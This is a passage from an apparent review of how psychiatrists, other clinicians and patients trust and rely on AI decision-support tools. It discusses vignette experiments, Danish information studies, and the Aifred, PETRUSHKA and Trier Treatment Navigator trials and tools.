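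However, the experiment does not establish this pattern. A significant difference in one condition and a non-significant difference in another do not show that the two conditions differ. The interaction tests whether the penalty on correct recommendations is larger than the penalty on incorrect ones. The estimated difference was 0.37 points (p = .079), which is not significant at the usual .05 threshold. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.78, so the two penalties could be equal. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect of the label, and comparing two such effects requires many more participants.

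The scale could also have produced the pattern. The lowest possible rating was 1, and wrong recommendations were already at 1.86 with the psychiatrist label, so the AI label had less room to lower them. The two penalties are much more alike when measured from the bottom of the scale. The AI label took away 18% of the rating of right recommendations (0.48 of 2.61 points) and 13% of the rating of wrong ones (0.11 of 0.86).

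The researchers suggest that people with no reason to look closely may fall back on a general impression of AI, while an obviously bad recommendation makes them stop and judge the content. The separate ratings of the summaries fit this explanation. The label had a large effect on ratings of usefulness and confidence, which a reader can give from a general impression. It had a smaller effect on ratings of accuracy and no significant effect on ratings of coverage of important information, both of which require comparing the summary with the full note. But these analyses were exploratory, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests.

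The fixed order of the visits allows another explanation. Participants in the AI group saw the "AI" recommend a harmful dose reduction at the second visit, before they rated its correct recommendation at the third. Some of the penalty may therefore have been a reaction to that error, as in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, rather than a prejudice they already had. A version of the experiment with several patients and a random order could distinguish the two.

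### Ratings are not decisions

Participants in the Canadian experiment rated recommendations without having to treat the patient, so the ratings do not show which recommendations they would have followed. A psychiatrist could rate an AI recommendation 3 out of 5 and a colleague's 4 out of 5 and still follow both.

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 invented cases, with ten right and 11 wrong AI recommendations. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated it on a seven-point scale and then learned whether it had been right. They gained points for good decisions and lost points for bad ones. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones, so they did notice a difference in quality. Yet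 they accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 50%. Their under-reliance rate was 16%.

The first figure may even be slightly too low and the second too high, because some participants had only 45 seconds per case and the analysis counted 50 missing answers as rejections. A paid survey panel recruited the participants without checking their credentials. Most were nurses, and they judged diagnoses outside mental health care. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to those of psychiatrists, but their ratings differed from their decisions, which is a good reason not to read the Canadian scores as a measure of reliance.

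In two experiments with chest X-rays, the effect of an AI label on doctors' ratings of advice did not match its effect on their decisions. In the first, radiologists rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but nearly a third of them always followed the wrong advice, whichever label it had. The second used the same materials with physicians who were not radiologists. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that the label barely changed these physicians' ratings, but that they diagnosed more accurately when they believed the advice came from an AI system.

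### What "the treating psychiatrist" implies

The Canadian experiment compared AI with the patient's treating psychiatrist, who had met her four times, could have noticed things that were not in the notes and was responsible for what happened to her. Although the recommendations were worded identically, a reader could reasonably think that the psychiatrist knew more than the AI. Giving the psychiatrist's recommendation extra weight is therefore not necessarily a sign of aversion to algorithms.

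Psychiatry depends so much on talking to the patient that even an omission from a summary can carry information. If the treating psychiatrist's summary doesn't mention a side effect, a colleague may assume that the psychiatrist and patient discussed it and that it was trivial, whereas the same omission by software looks like an oversight.

A better study would compare the software with an outside psychiatrist who had read the same notes and never met the patient. If psychiatrists still penalized the software, the reason would have to be that it is a machine. If they didn't, the original result would mostly reflect a preference for people who know the patient, and developers could not remove that preference by making psychiatrists more comfortable with AI.

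Politeness may also explain the preference for the psychiatrist label, since doctors may hesitate to criticise a colleague. The researchers reasoned that residents would feel this pressure more than senior staff, but residents showed no larger preference. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because senior psychiatrists may be just as polite.

### Information for patients and staff in Denmark

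If people distrust a tool before anyone has used it, a hospital may try to reduce that distrust with information. Two randomised experiments in the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region tested this approach using very brief information.

The first study, *Patient trust in the use of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems* (2024), by Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues, invited 6,000 adults in treatment to take a survey, and 992 completed it. One group saw four slides about how a machine-learning model could support decisions in psychiatry, a second saw four slides about how clinicians ordinarily make decisions without a model, and a third saw no slides. The second group was included to test whether any effect came from the information about models or simply from reading something friendly about the service.

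The slides about models explained that a computer can learn patterns from, for example, 10,000 old patient records and use them to suggest a diagnosis. In a short conversation that followed, a doctor tells a patient under treatment for anxiety that a computer program has suggested depression, that the doctor is inclined to agree, and that more questions would help. The patient replies that they had wondered about depression too. The slides added that health professionals always make the final decision and that services may use models only once these have been shown to "perform reliably". They gave no accuracy figure and no example of a model making a mistake.

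All participants then rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement with nine statements, including three that expressed trust and five that expressed distrust. Patients who had read about models scored 5% higher on trust than those who had read about ordinary decisions (95% confidence interval 1% to 9%) and 4% higher than those who had read nothing. Their distrust was 3% and 4% lower, respectively. The slides about ordinary decisions had no measurable effect, so the content about models seems to have caused the difference. It raised the average rating of each statement about trust by roughly half a point out of ten.

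*Receiving Information on Machine Learning‐Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Psychiatric Services* (Perfalk, Bernstorff and colleagues, 2025) reports the staff experiment, which had the same three groups. Of the 2,838 employees invited, 780 completed it. Information about models raised trust by 5% compared with either control group. It lowered distrust by 4% compared with information about ordinary decisions and by 3% compared with no information. The similarity to the patients' results suggests that a few slides can change staff attitudes about as readily as patients' attitudes.

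The slides appeared to raise trust more in some groups of patients than in others. Compared with information about ordinary decisions, they raised women's trust by 2.1 points on a 30-point scale and men's by 0.1. The gain was 1.7 points for patients with depression, other mood disorders or anxiety, and 0.9 for those with psychotic and other disorders. Perfalk and colleagues suggest that men may already have known more about machine learning, and that people with psychosis, who often trust mental health professionals less, may also have less trust in the information those professionals provide. The group with mood and anxiety disorders also contained more women, so the differences by sex and by diagnosis may partly overlap.

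These subgroup results need the same caution as the Canadian ones. The difference in trust between women and men, estimated from the confidence intervals, is 2.0 points, with a rough 95% range of −0.5 to 4.5. The difference between the diagnostic groups is even less certain. For distrust, the difference between the sexes is statistically significant in the comparison with ordinary information, but not in the comparison with no information. Because the patients were divided in seven ways, one such result could easily arise by chance.

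About one in six of the invited patients finished the survey, and a technical fault kept some Android users from opening the link. The researchers also excluded patients under coercive treatment, who might have more reason than most to distrust a system that advises their doctors. Participants answered straight after reading, so the study does not show whether the effect lasted until their next appointment.

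### Does more trust improve reliance?

Both Danish experiments measured attitudes towards decision support in general. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so the results cannot show whether reliance became more appropriate.

A simple calculation shows what it would depend on. Suppose that a leaflet makes clinicians more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, by the same amount *d*. If a share *p* of the advice is right, they will accept *pd* more right advice and (1 − *p*)*d* more wrong advice. The share of advice that they handle appropriately changes by

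*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*.

If a model is right 70 times in 100, raising acceptance by ten percentage points means that clinicians follow seven more good recommendations and three more bad ones, a net gain of four. If the model is right only 40 times in 100, they follow four more good recommendations and six more bad ones, a net loss of two. If following a bad recommendation does four times as much harm as following a good one does good, the model must be right more than 80% of the time for the extra trust to do more good than harm.

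The slides shown to the Danish patients would have been equally persuasive for any of these models, because nothing in them depended on how well a model performed. Of the nine statements, agreement changed most for the worry that machine learning would increase the risk of error. It fell by about 0.8 points out of ten, although the slides contained no data about errors. Concern that the health service would become too dependent on such models did not fall significantly.

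There is still a reasonable case for the slides. A patient who thinks a computer alone will choose their treatment is mistaken, and correcting that belief is good even if it raises trust. But much of the reassurance came from the promise that professionals make the final decision. Their review protects patients only if they notice when the model is wrong, which prescribers in the antidepressant experiment often failed to do.

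Adding an accuracy figure would help people distrust a poor model, but clinicians would still not know which recommendations to reject. Someone who knows that a tool is right 70% of the time can work out whether following all its advice would beat their own judgement. To do better than that, they also need to know which kinds of patient it tends to fail with. The patients seem to have wanted this kind of information. Their median agreement that they should be able to get an explanation of a model's recommendation was 10 out of 10, and those who had read about models wanted an explanation slightly more than those who had read nothing.

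A small change in attitude may also have no effect on decisions. In the first experiment of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated 89% of the patients whom the faulty AI had labelled highly sensitive to the drug and 56% of those labelled less sensitive, and their attitudes to AI made no significant difference. In a second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, and the physicians did not realise this. If doctors' attitudes do not predict how closely they follow a wrong label, a leaflet that shifts those attitudes by half a point may produce neither the benefit nor the harm that the calculation allows for.

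Longer education may have different effects from four slides. In *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*, psychiatrists who had received AI training expressed more trust in AI's future role than those who had not (a median of 5 out of 5, compared with 4), but enthusiasts may be more likely to take such courses. In the Canadian experiment, by contrast, participants more familiar with machine learning rated AI summaries lower, though very few were familiar with it. People who learn more about how models work can also learn how they fail, so good training might lower trust in some tools. A hospital that judges its training by how much trust increases would count that as a failure.

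### How patients and colleagues judge clinicians who use AI

Clinicians may also be reluctant to use a tool because of what others will think of them. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a family doctor. Some versions mentioned that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, treatment or administration. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Trustworthiness fell from 3.88 out of 5 to between 3.61 and 3.66. People were also less willing to book an appointment, even when the doctor used AI for administration.

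Patients' trust can depend on what the AI tool does and when the doctor looks at its output. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked German adults to imagine being patients at an eye clinic. In their first experiment, with 489 people, trust in the medical decision averaged 5.28 out of 7 when the doctor used no AI, 5.37 when software only highlighted features in an image, and 5.00 when the software suggested a diagnosis. In a second experiment, with 570 people, a suggested diagnosis lowered trust by 0.64 points compared with highlighting if the doctor looked at the image and the AI output together. If the doctor assessed the image first, the difference was about 0.2 points and not statistically significant.

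The doctors studied by Xu and colleagues also did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Assessing the patient first may therefore protect both the decision and the patient's trust in it. But the German participants were mostly young adults imagining an eye examination, and a psychiatric assessment has no image that a doctor can visibly inspect before consulting the computer.

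In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) presented six medical scenarios, including one about depression, to 1,185 American adults. In the depression scenario, the doctor recommended a psychiatric evaluation because of the person's risk factors. Across all six scenarios, people trusted a doctor alone most, a doctor with a simple risk calculator less, and a doctor with AI least. When asked which they would prefer, however, they most often chose the doctor with the calculator in every scenario except depression, where 42% preferred the doctor alone, 40% the doctor with a calculator and 18% the doctor with AI.

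The survey's definitions may have strengthened participants' preference for the calculator over AI. Participants read that a calculator's results are easy to explain because it uses simple maths, and that AI's rules cannot always be explained. Some of the preference may therefore be for explanations, which would fit the Danish patients' answers.

Colleagues can judge a clinician's use of AI more harshly than patients do. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians read about a physician and rated their clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 if the physician used no generative AI, 4.99 if they used it to verify a decision, and 3.79 if they used it as the main basis for the decision. The same clinicians agreed that such tools could improve accuracy. A resident who expects this reaction from a supervisor has a motive to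 reject good advice from an AI tool, or to follow it without disclosing its source.

Not disclosing AI use would be risky with patients who want to know about it. Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* expected patients to trust their use of AI in mental health care as long as they were open about it. The college-aged counselling clients in *I Don’t Trust AI* also wanted openness, but one said she would stop seeing a counsellor who used AI in or around her sessions. Disclosure would end the treatment for a client like her, and a clinician who fears that may prefer not to use the tool at all. None of these studies measured whether such fears change how clinicians respond to AI advice.

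People may also react less strongly to AI during treatment than their earlier statements about it suggest. *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) varied the label in a real nine-week treatment, although it studied written feedback to patients rather than decision support. Some patients received feedback from a therapist, and others received feedback drafted by a language model and checked by a psychologist. Within each group, the researchers told some patients the true source and misled the rest, after patients had consented to possible deception.

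Before treatment began, 74% of the people screened for the trial rated the treatment as more credible with human feedback than with AI feedback. But whether patients were told that the feedback came from a human or from AI had no detectable effect on their symptoms or on their relationship with whoever they thought was writing to them. The trial stopped early, with 263 of a planned 480 participants, and could have missed a moderate effect. Many patients also doubted what they had been told. On a scale from 0 (certainly AI) to 100 (certainly human), those told that a human was writing rated the writer only 47, compared with 27 among those told that it was AI.

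## Depression treatment tools in the consulting room

Most of the experiments described so far used invented patients, but two tools for choosing an antidepressant have been tested with real patients in randomised trials. Aifred, made by the Montreal company Aifred Health, combines a treatment guideline with a model's estimate of the chance that each drug will bring remission (a near-complete recovery from symptoms). PETRUSHKA, developed at the University of Oxford, combines evidence from drug trials with the patient's characteristics and views about side effects. Both trials reported better results with the tool, but this does not show that clinicians relied on the advice appropriately, because a patient can do well whether the clinician followed the advice, ignored it or just had a better conversation because of the tool.

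### Aifred: a guideline and a prediction

Patients using Aifred fill in symptom questionnaires on a phone or computer. At each visit, the clinician looks at the scores and can open a decision tree that follows the 2016 Canadian guidelines for depression. The tree takes account of how severe the depression is, how it has changed and what the patient is already taking, and lists treatment options with standard doses.

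The page where the clinician chooses a treatment also shows the model's predicted chance of remission for that patient, as a percentage, with each of eight common antidepressants and two combinations. It ranks these options from highest to lowest, as clinicians had asked during development. It also lists the guideline's other treatments, without percentages. The clinician can prescribe any treatment on the page.

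This is the ten-treatment model described earlier, with an area under the curve of 0.65. It tends to rank escitalopram first, while its ranking of the other drugs varies more between patients. A clinician who prescribes escitalopram may be following the model or may have chosen a common first-line drug independently, so prescriptions are a poor guide to how much clinicians rely on the model. Because escitalopram is such a common choice, a poor recommendation will often look reasonable.

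The developers first tested Aifred in a simulation centre, with actors as patients, and then in a feasibility study in real clinics. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Feasibility Study of an AI-Powered Clinical Decision Aid* describes a version that predicted the chance of response as well as remission for each treatment. The developers concluded from these studies that the system was feasible, easy to use and probably safe. A simulation with actors can show how a screen affects a conversation, but not whether depression improves, so it took a trial to find out whether patients benefited.

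### The Aifred trial

Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, randomised 47 clinicians at nine Canadian and American sites. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who used the tool with some patients might apply what they learned from it to the others. Clinicians in the control group received the same guideline training and their patients' questionnaire scores, so the groups differed only in access to the decision tree and the predictions. Neither the patients nor the raters who measured their depression knew which group the patients were in.

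After 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (28.6%) in the Aifred group were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group (p = .01). Patients in the Aifred group also improved faster, at 1.26 points a week on a standard depression scale compared with 0.37 in the control group. The differences in average improvement and in the share of patients whose symptoms fell by half were large but not quite statistically significant.

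The remission result depends heavily on the fact that no control patients reached remission. The trial ran out of money and stopped early, which left only 19 patients in the control group. Benrimoh and colleagues point out that about 10% of similar patients in other studies reached remission, which would be about two of the 19. If two control patients had reached remission, the same statistical test would have given a p-value of about .19, well short of significance.

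Clinicians with Aifred also recruited more patients (53 compared with 21), which may mean they were more motivated and put more effort into treatment. Many of the researchers were employees or shareholders of the company, and they call for independent teams to repeat the trial.

The trial recorded what clinicians opened at each visit:

| Visit | Logged in | Opened the guideline tree | Opened the predictions |
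|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 69% | 67% |
| Week 2 | 80% | 80% | 7% |
| Weeks 4–6 | 74% | 74% | 0% |
| Week 8 | 71% | 68% | 3% |
| Week 12 | 56% | 47% | 0% |

The developers designed the predictions for the start of treatment, so the steep drop in use after the first visit is not a sign of distrust. But clinicians did not always look at the predictions even at the start. The article describes the figures as shares of clinicians, although they fit shares of patient visits better (67% is 32 of the 48 first visits). If they are shares of visits, clinicians opened the predictions for at most about 35 of those 48 patients. Three of the 16 clinicians who recruited patients never opened them.

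By contrast, clinicians kept using the guideline tree for most of the 12 weeks. If the tool helped, much of the benefit may have come from prompts to adjust treatment when a patient was not improving, and the trial cannot separate the effect of these prompts from that of the model's predictions. The article does not report how often clinicians prescribed the top-ranked drug, so it gives no rate of over-reliance or under-reliance.

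### PETRUSHKA: asking the patient about side effects

PETRUSHKA covers a single decision, which antidepressant to start. It takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026). Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, describe how it works:

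1. The patient answers questionnaires about their background, symptoms and earlier treatment. The clinician adds other illnesses and medicines and can rule out particular drugs.
2. The patient chooses whether to give preferences about side effects and, if so, which ones they most want to avoid.
3. The screen presents three antidepressants. Up to five dots show how strongly the tool recommends each one, and numbers and bars show the chance of the side effects the patient selected. The clinician can also look up predictions for all 30 side effects.
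4. The patient and clinician choose one. The tool then displays the drug's name and explains how to start it.

Clinicians can therefore rule out unsafe drugs before they see any advice. This order may offer some protection, just as doctors in Xu and colleagues' study were protected by making their own diagnosis first. However, ruling out unsafe drugs is not the same as making a provisional choice, and it will not protect a patient from a safe drug that doesn't work.

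Withholding a drug's name until the end may stop people from choosing it just because they have heard of it, but it could also delay an objection from a patient who remembers that the drug made them ill.

Patients had a large part in the design. After focus groups with clinicians, patients and carers, the researchers set up a group of 15 people in the UK, including people with depression and carers, which met monthly for six months. The group discussed which side effects to include, how to explain uncertainty, and whether to make the questions about preferences optional for patients who do not want an active role in the decision. The researchers also interviewed ten clinicians, mostly about how to present benefits and harms.

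### How PETRUSHKA ranks the drugs

To predict how severe a patient's symptoms will be after eight weeks on a drug, PETRUSHKA adds two estimates:

predicted score on drug X = predicted score on fluoxetine + difference between X and fluoxetine.

The first estimate comes from the records of 187,757 patients in England who took fluoxetine, and the second from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants. If the first estimate is that a patient would score 12 on fluoxetine, and the second is that a similar patient would score one point lower on mirtazapine, the tool predicts a score of 11 on mirtazapine. It estimates the chance of stopping each drug, and of each side effect, in a similar way.

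The tool then combines effectiveness, the chance of stopping treatment and side effects into a value between 0 and 1, with each counting for a third. The patient's preferences determine how the third for side effects is divided among them. If a patient cared equally about five side effects, each would count for about 7% of the total. The first version fixed the thirds, so a patient who would put up with any side effect to get better could not make effectiveness count for more.

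The predictions are less personal than the display may suggest. Only 12 of the 30 side effects had enough data for a model based on individual patients, and the researchers kept such a model if its area under the curve was at least 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. For the rest, they estimated the risks from pooled trial results. The model for symptoms on fluoxetine was off by 4.56 points on average, apparently on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Patients have little reason to treat the difference between a drug with five dots and one with four as precise.

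### The PETRUSHKA trial

Cipriani and colleagues published the randomised trial in *JAMA* in March 2026. They assigned 540 adults with major depression at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK to PETRUSHKA or usual care. They excluded people who had taken an antidepressant in the previous four weeks and people whose depression had not responded to two or more drugs. The main outcome was whether patients had stopped the antidepressant for any reason by week eight.

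HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout in Major Depressive Disorder* reports results for the 493 patients in the primary analysis. By eight weeks, 41 of 241 patients (17%) in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped taking their antidepressant, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88). Side effects led 9% of the PETRUSHKA group to stop, compared with 16% in usual care. For roughly every ten patients who used the tool, one more was still taking the drug at eight weeks than under usual care.

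This improvement is useful, but smaller than the team's plain-English summary on the trial registry ISRCTN suggests. In the PETRUSHKA group, 83% of patients continued, compared with 73% in usual care, so they were about 14% more likely to continue and about 40% less likely to stop. The summary wrongly describes them as around 40% more likely to continue.

Patients can also stay on a drug without benefiting from it. The groups did not differ significantly in depression or anxiety at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, patients who had used PETRUSHKA reported less anxiety and less depression, averaging 7.1 on the PHQ-9 compared with 9.2 in the other group. But those depression scores came from 129 patients in each group, less than half of those randomised, according to ReachMD's *Decision Support Tool Personalizes Antidepressant Treatment in MDD* (2026). If the patients who dropped out differed between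 the groups, the comparison could overstate or understate the tool's effect.

The patients also knew whether they had used the tool, which could have influenced how they rated their symptoms. Psychiatric News Alert's *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that psychiatric assessors who did not know which group each patient was in found no significant difference in symptoms at eight or 24 weeks. This is a good reason to give the continuation result more weight than the symptom result.

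The lack of double blinding affects continuation too. A patient who has helped to choose a drug may keep taking it for longer, even if it is no better than the alternative. On the other hand, the researchers randomised patients rather than clinicians, so clinicians may have used what they learned from the tool with patients in usual care. That would have made the measured benefit smaller than the real one.

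### Primary care and psychiatry

Cipriani and colleagues suggest that PETRUSHKA is most useful outside psychiatry, because psychiatrists know a wider range of antidepressants. In an editorial on the trial, Gregory Simon agrees and adds that patients who seek out a specialist may be more motivated to stay on a drug. This is plausible, and in a small experiment by Kleinerman and colleagues, 78% of primary care physicians but only 38% of psychiatrists said that plain probabilities had changed their choice.

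The trial included too few patients treated by psychiatrists to show whether PETRUSHKA helps, harms or makes no difference in psychiatric practice. According to Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026), 36 of 226 primary care patients stopped treatment with the tool, compared with 66 of 234 with usual care. Subtracting these from the trial's totals leaves only 33 patients treated by psychiatrists, of whom five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it.

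### Did clinicians follow PETRUSHKA?

The tool clearly changed prescribing. In the PETRUSHKA group, 29% of patients received mirtazapine, 28% escitalopram and 24% vortioxetine. In usual care, 52% received sertraline, 15% citalopram and 9% fluoxetine. Given such a large difference, clinicians and patients are unlikely to have ignored the advice.

These figures do not show how often they chose the drug with the strongest recommendation, or why they rejected it when they did. The outcomes listed in ISRCTN's *Choosing the right antidepressant for people with unipolar depression* (2022) include adherence, symptoms, quality of life and costs, but not how often people followed the tool. The study recorded every final choice, so the researchers could compare these with the ranked lists. The project's protocol, *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*, also included plans to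 explore trust in the tool, which is not among the registered outcomes either.

Even a rate of agreement would not be enough, because clinics can get equally good outcomes while relying on a tool very differently. Suppose a tool's first choice suits 60 patients in 100, while the drug a clinician would otherwise pick suits half of any group of patients. One clinic with 100 patients follows every recommendation, and 60 do well. Another clinic of the same size follows 40 of the 60 good recommendations and 20 of the 40 bad ones. Half of the 40 patients whose recommendations it rejects do well on the clinician's choice, so 60 do well there too. Both clinics do better than the 50 they would have reached without the tool, but the over-reliance rate, the share of bad recommendations followed, is 100% in the first and 50% in the second.

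To distinguish the two clinics, researchers would have to know which advice was wrong for which patient. They usually cannot establish this in a trial with real patients, but in a vignette experiment they decide it in advance.

### What primary care clinicians wanted

Trials also show little about how clinicians would fit such a tool into a working day. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) asked 14 primary care clinicians at an American academic medical centre to help design a tool for choosing antidepressants. Ten discussed a first prototype in half-hour video sessions. Eight, including four of those ten, tried a revised version with a fictional patient.

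The first prototype predicted how likely a patient was to stay on the same drug for three months and to drop out of treatment early. It included a chart of the features behind each prediction and a set of prescribing rules, such as favouring bupropion for patients with poor concentration.

All of the clinicians said they chose treatments together with their patients. They pointed out that medical records do not contain patients' preferences, so a model based on those records cannot take those preferences into account. One wanted to click on the two side effects that worried a patient and see which drug came up. PETRUSHKA now does something close to this. Others wanted material they could show to patients or print for them.

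The clinicians also wanted predictions they could act on. A prediction that a patient was at high risk of dropping out was useful because they could arrange an earlier phone call, add therapy or increase the dose more slowly. They were warier of a prediction that a patient would stay on treatment. One said it might lead to longer gaps between later appointments. Another worried that a supposedly stable patient might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch, and missing those side effects would be an omission error.

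Time was the main constraint. An American primary care appointment lasts about 20 minutes on average, during which the clinician has to hear the patient's symptoms and history and choose a treatment. Even three minutes with PETRUSHKA would take up 15% of the appointment. In Kleinerman and colleagues' online experiment, physicians took five to seven minutes on average with each version of their tool, with no patient present.

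Clinicians seldom raised trust themselves. When the researchers asked about it, the clinicians said they had no time to judge each prediction and would decide once whether to use the tool. They would base that decision on randomised trials, colleagues' experience or the backing of a major medical society. The chart of contributing features did not help them, and one clinician called the features "a little random". In the second prototype, the researchers replaced the chart with a link to information about how they had validated the model.

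### When advice conflicts with the guideline

The clinicians' attitude to explanations changed when the tool's output surprised them. One saw that the tool's favoured drugs included nortriptyline, an older antidepressant she would rarely consider even as a third choice, and said she would stop and think again about the patient's pain and migraines. Another could not understand why a fairly healthy middle-aged patient had a high risk of dropping out. In such cases, the clinicians wanted to know what caused the result, but most abandoned the recommendation.

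Jacobs and colleagues therefore propose explanations that clinicians can open on demand and that compare the tool's advice with the guideline. Each would show why the tool ranks a particular drug above the guideline's usual choice, rather than list everything that contributed to the prediction. This would take less time than an explanation for every prediction, and it would address the question a surprised clinician has.

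A clinician who checks only surprising advice would still miss many errors, such as a wrong recommendation for a familiar drug. Aifred tends to favour escitalopram, for example, which few clinicians would think to question. If clinicians usually abandon surprising advice, they also lose whatever the model could have added to their judgement, because advice they already agree with does not change their decisions.

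Clinicians may also act on surprising advice differently than their comments about it suggest. The prescribers in the vignette experiment made worse choices after wrong recommendations, including one that contradicted published guidelines.

A busy doctor can reasonably decide once whether to trust a tool, and a large randomised trial is good evidence for that decision. But such a trial shows only that using the tool helps on average. In an interview with HCPLive (2026), Cipriani warned people "not to trust automatically any kind of tool", because predictions may not hold for patients unlike those in the original data. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that if clinicians won't check each prediction, developers have to find out beforehand when the model is likely to be wrong, and perhaps withhold its advice in those cases.

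### The patient as a check on the advice

In shared decision-making, the patient and clinician choose a treatment together, so a second person can object to the software's recommendation. The patient may know that a similar drug once made them ill, or that they cannot risk drowsiness because they drive for a living. A hurried clinician might not ask about these things, and the software may have no fields for them.

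Emma, one of Kleinerman and colleagues' invented patients, has moderate depression and is very worried about weight gain and sexual side effects. Her simulated chance of remission is 46% with sertraline and 39% with bupropion, but sertraline carries a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, compared with 5% for bupropion. A tool that ranked drugs by remission alone would put sertraline first, but only Emma can say whether the higher chance of remission is worth the added risk. Some of the physicians made the same point, and one objected that weights set by experts "are no substitute for engaging patients in their own care".

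Patients are much less able to catch a wrong prediction. Emma cannot tell whether her chance of remission on sertraline is 46%, and if the figure is wrong, it will mislead her and her doctor in the same way. She may also agree with whatever treatment the doctor and the computer both seem to recommend. Shared decision-making therefore protects only weakly against errors in the model, though it protects well against advice that doesn't reflect what the patient wants.

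Discussing patients' preferences may account for much of PETRUSHKA's success. The trial could not determine whether patients stayed on treatment because the tool matched them with better drugs or because somebody had asked what mattered to them. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani acknowledged this and said that finding out would require a much larger study with a different design, such as a factorial trial. In the simplest version, some patients would receive the predictions, some would discuss their preferences, some would do both and some neither. If the discussion worked as well without the predictions, clinics could get most of the benefit without a model or the risk of relying on it too much.

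A factorial trial would still not show whether patients help clinicians reject bad advice. Researchers could test that safely in a simulation centre like the one Aifred used, with actors playing the patients. They would make the tool recommend the wrong drug, have the actor mention a bad reaction to a related drug in half of the consultations, and record how often clinicians prescribed the recommended drug anyway.

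## Personalised recommendations for psychotherapists

A guideline may recommend cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for a patient's diagnosis, but the therapist still has to decide whether to start working on the patient's problems straight away or build motivation first. If software advises on that choice, it is harder to check whether the therapist followed the advice than it is with a prescription, which leaves a pharmacy record.

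The Trier Treatment Navigator recommends a strategy for each patient before treatment starts and warns the therapist if the patient later falls behind (Lutz, Schaffrath and colleagues, 2023, *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy*). Wolfgang Lutz's group developed it at the University of Trier in Germany. Therapists use it during their clinical training at the university's outpatient clinic and can overrule it.

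### Recommending a strategy

The recommendation covers the first ten sessions and has three options: a problem-solving strategy, a motivation-oriented strategy or a mixture. It draws on the records of 1,234 earlier patients and on their therapists' reports of which strategy they had used. For each new patient, the software:

1. finds the earlier patients who were most similar at the start (their "nearest neighbours"), using characteristics that correlate with improvement;
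2. groups them by the strategy their therapists used;
3. calculates how much each group improved;
4. shows the therapist the results as a graph.

If similar patients improved on average by 0.9 standard deviations with problem-solving, 0.6 with motivational work and 0.7 with a mixture, the graph would show the most improvement for problem-solving.

The weakness of this method is that the earlier therapists had reasons for their choices. If they used motivational work mainly with reluctant patients, and the records do not fully capture reluctance, motivational work will look less effective than it is and the software will recommend it too rarely.

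Models that match patients to therapies also tend to perform best on the data used to build them. Lutz's group helped develop four models that choose between whole therapies. The table shows the difference in outcome, in standard deviations, between patients who happened to receive the recommended therapy and those who did not.

| Choice | Patients in the test | All patients | Strongest recommendations only |
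|---|---|---|---|
| Two therapies for post-traumatic stress | The 317 used to build the model | 0.40 | – |
| Three forms of exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress | The 149 used to build the model | 0.47 | – |
| CBT or psychodynamic therapy | 413 others from the same dataset | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| CBT or person-centred therapy for depression | 255 from a different dataset | 0.21 | 0.38 |

With new patients, the benefit was statistically significant only where the model made a strong recommendation. In the third study, the strongest recommendations covered half of the patients. If that half gained 0.33 and the average gain across all patients was 0.09, the other half must have done about 0.15 worse with the recommended therapy, which is small enough to be chance. A therapist who ignores a weak recommendation from such a model loses little or nothing, so it would be odd to call that under-reliance.

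### Warning that a patient is falling behind

Patients fill in a short symptom questionnaire at every session. The Navigator plots their scores against the course it predicts from similar earlier patients, along with a boundary above which treatment is more likely to fail. A score above the boundary triggers a warning symbol.

*Why do patients go off track?* explains the calculation. The software again looks for nearest neighbours, but only among patients whose treatment went well. It fits a curve to their scores using the logarithm of the session number, so predicted improvement is fast at first and slower later. On a simple logarithmic curve, a patient improves as much between sessions 1 and 2 as between sessions 10 and 20. The software recalculates the boundary at each session from the sixth to the thirtieth, based partly on how the patient has changed so far.

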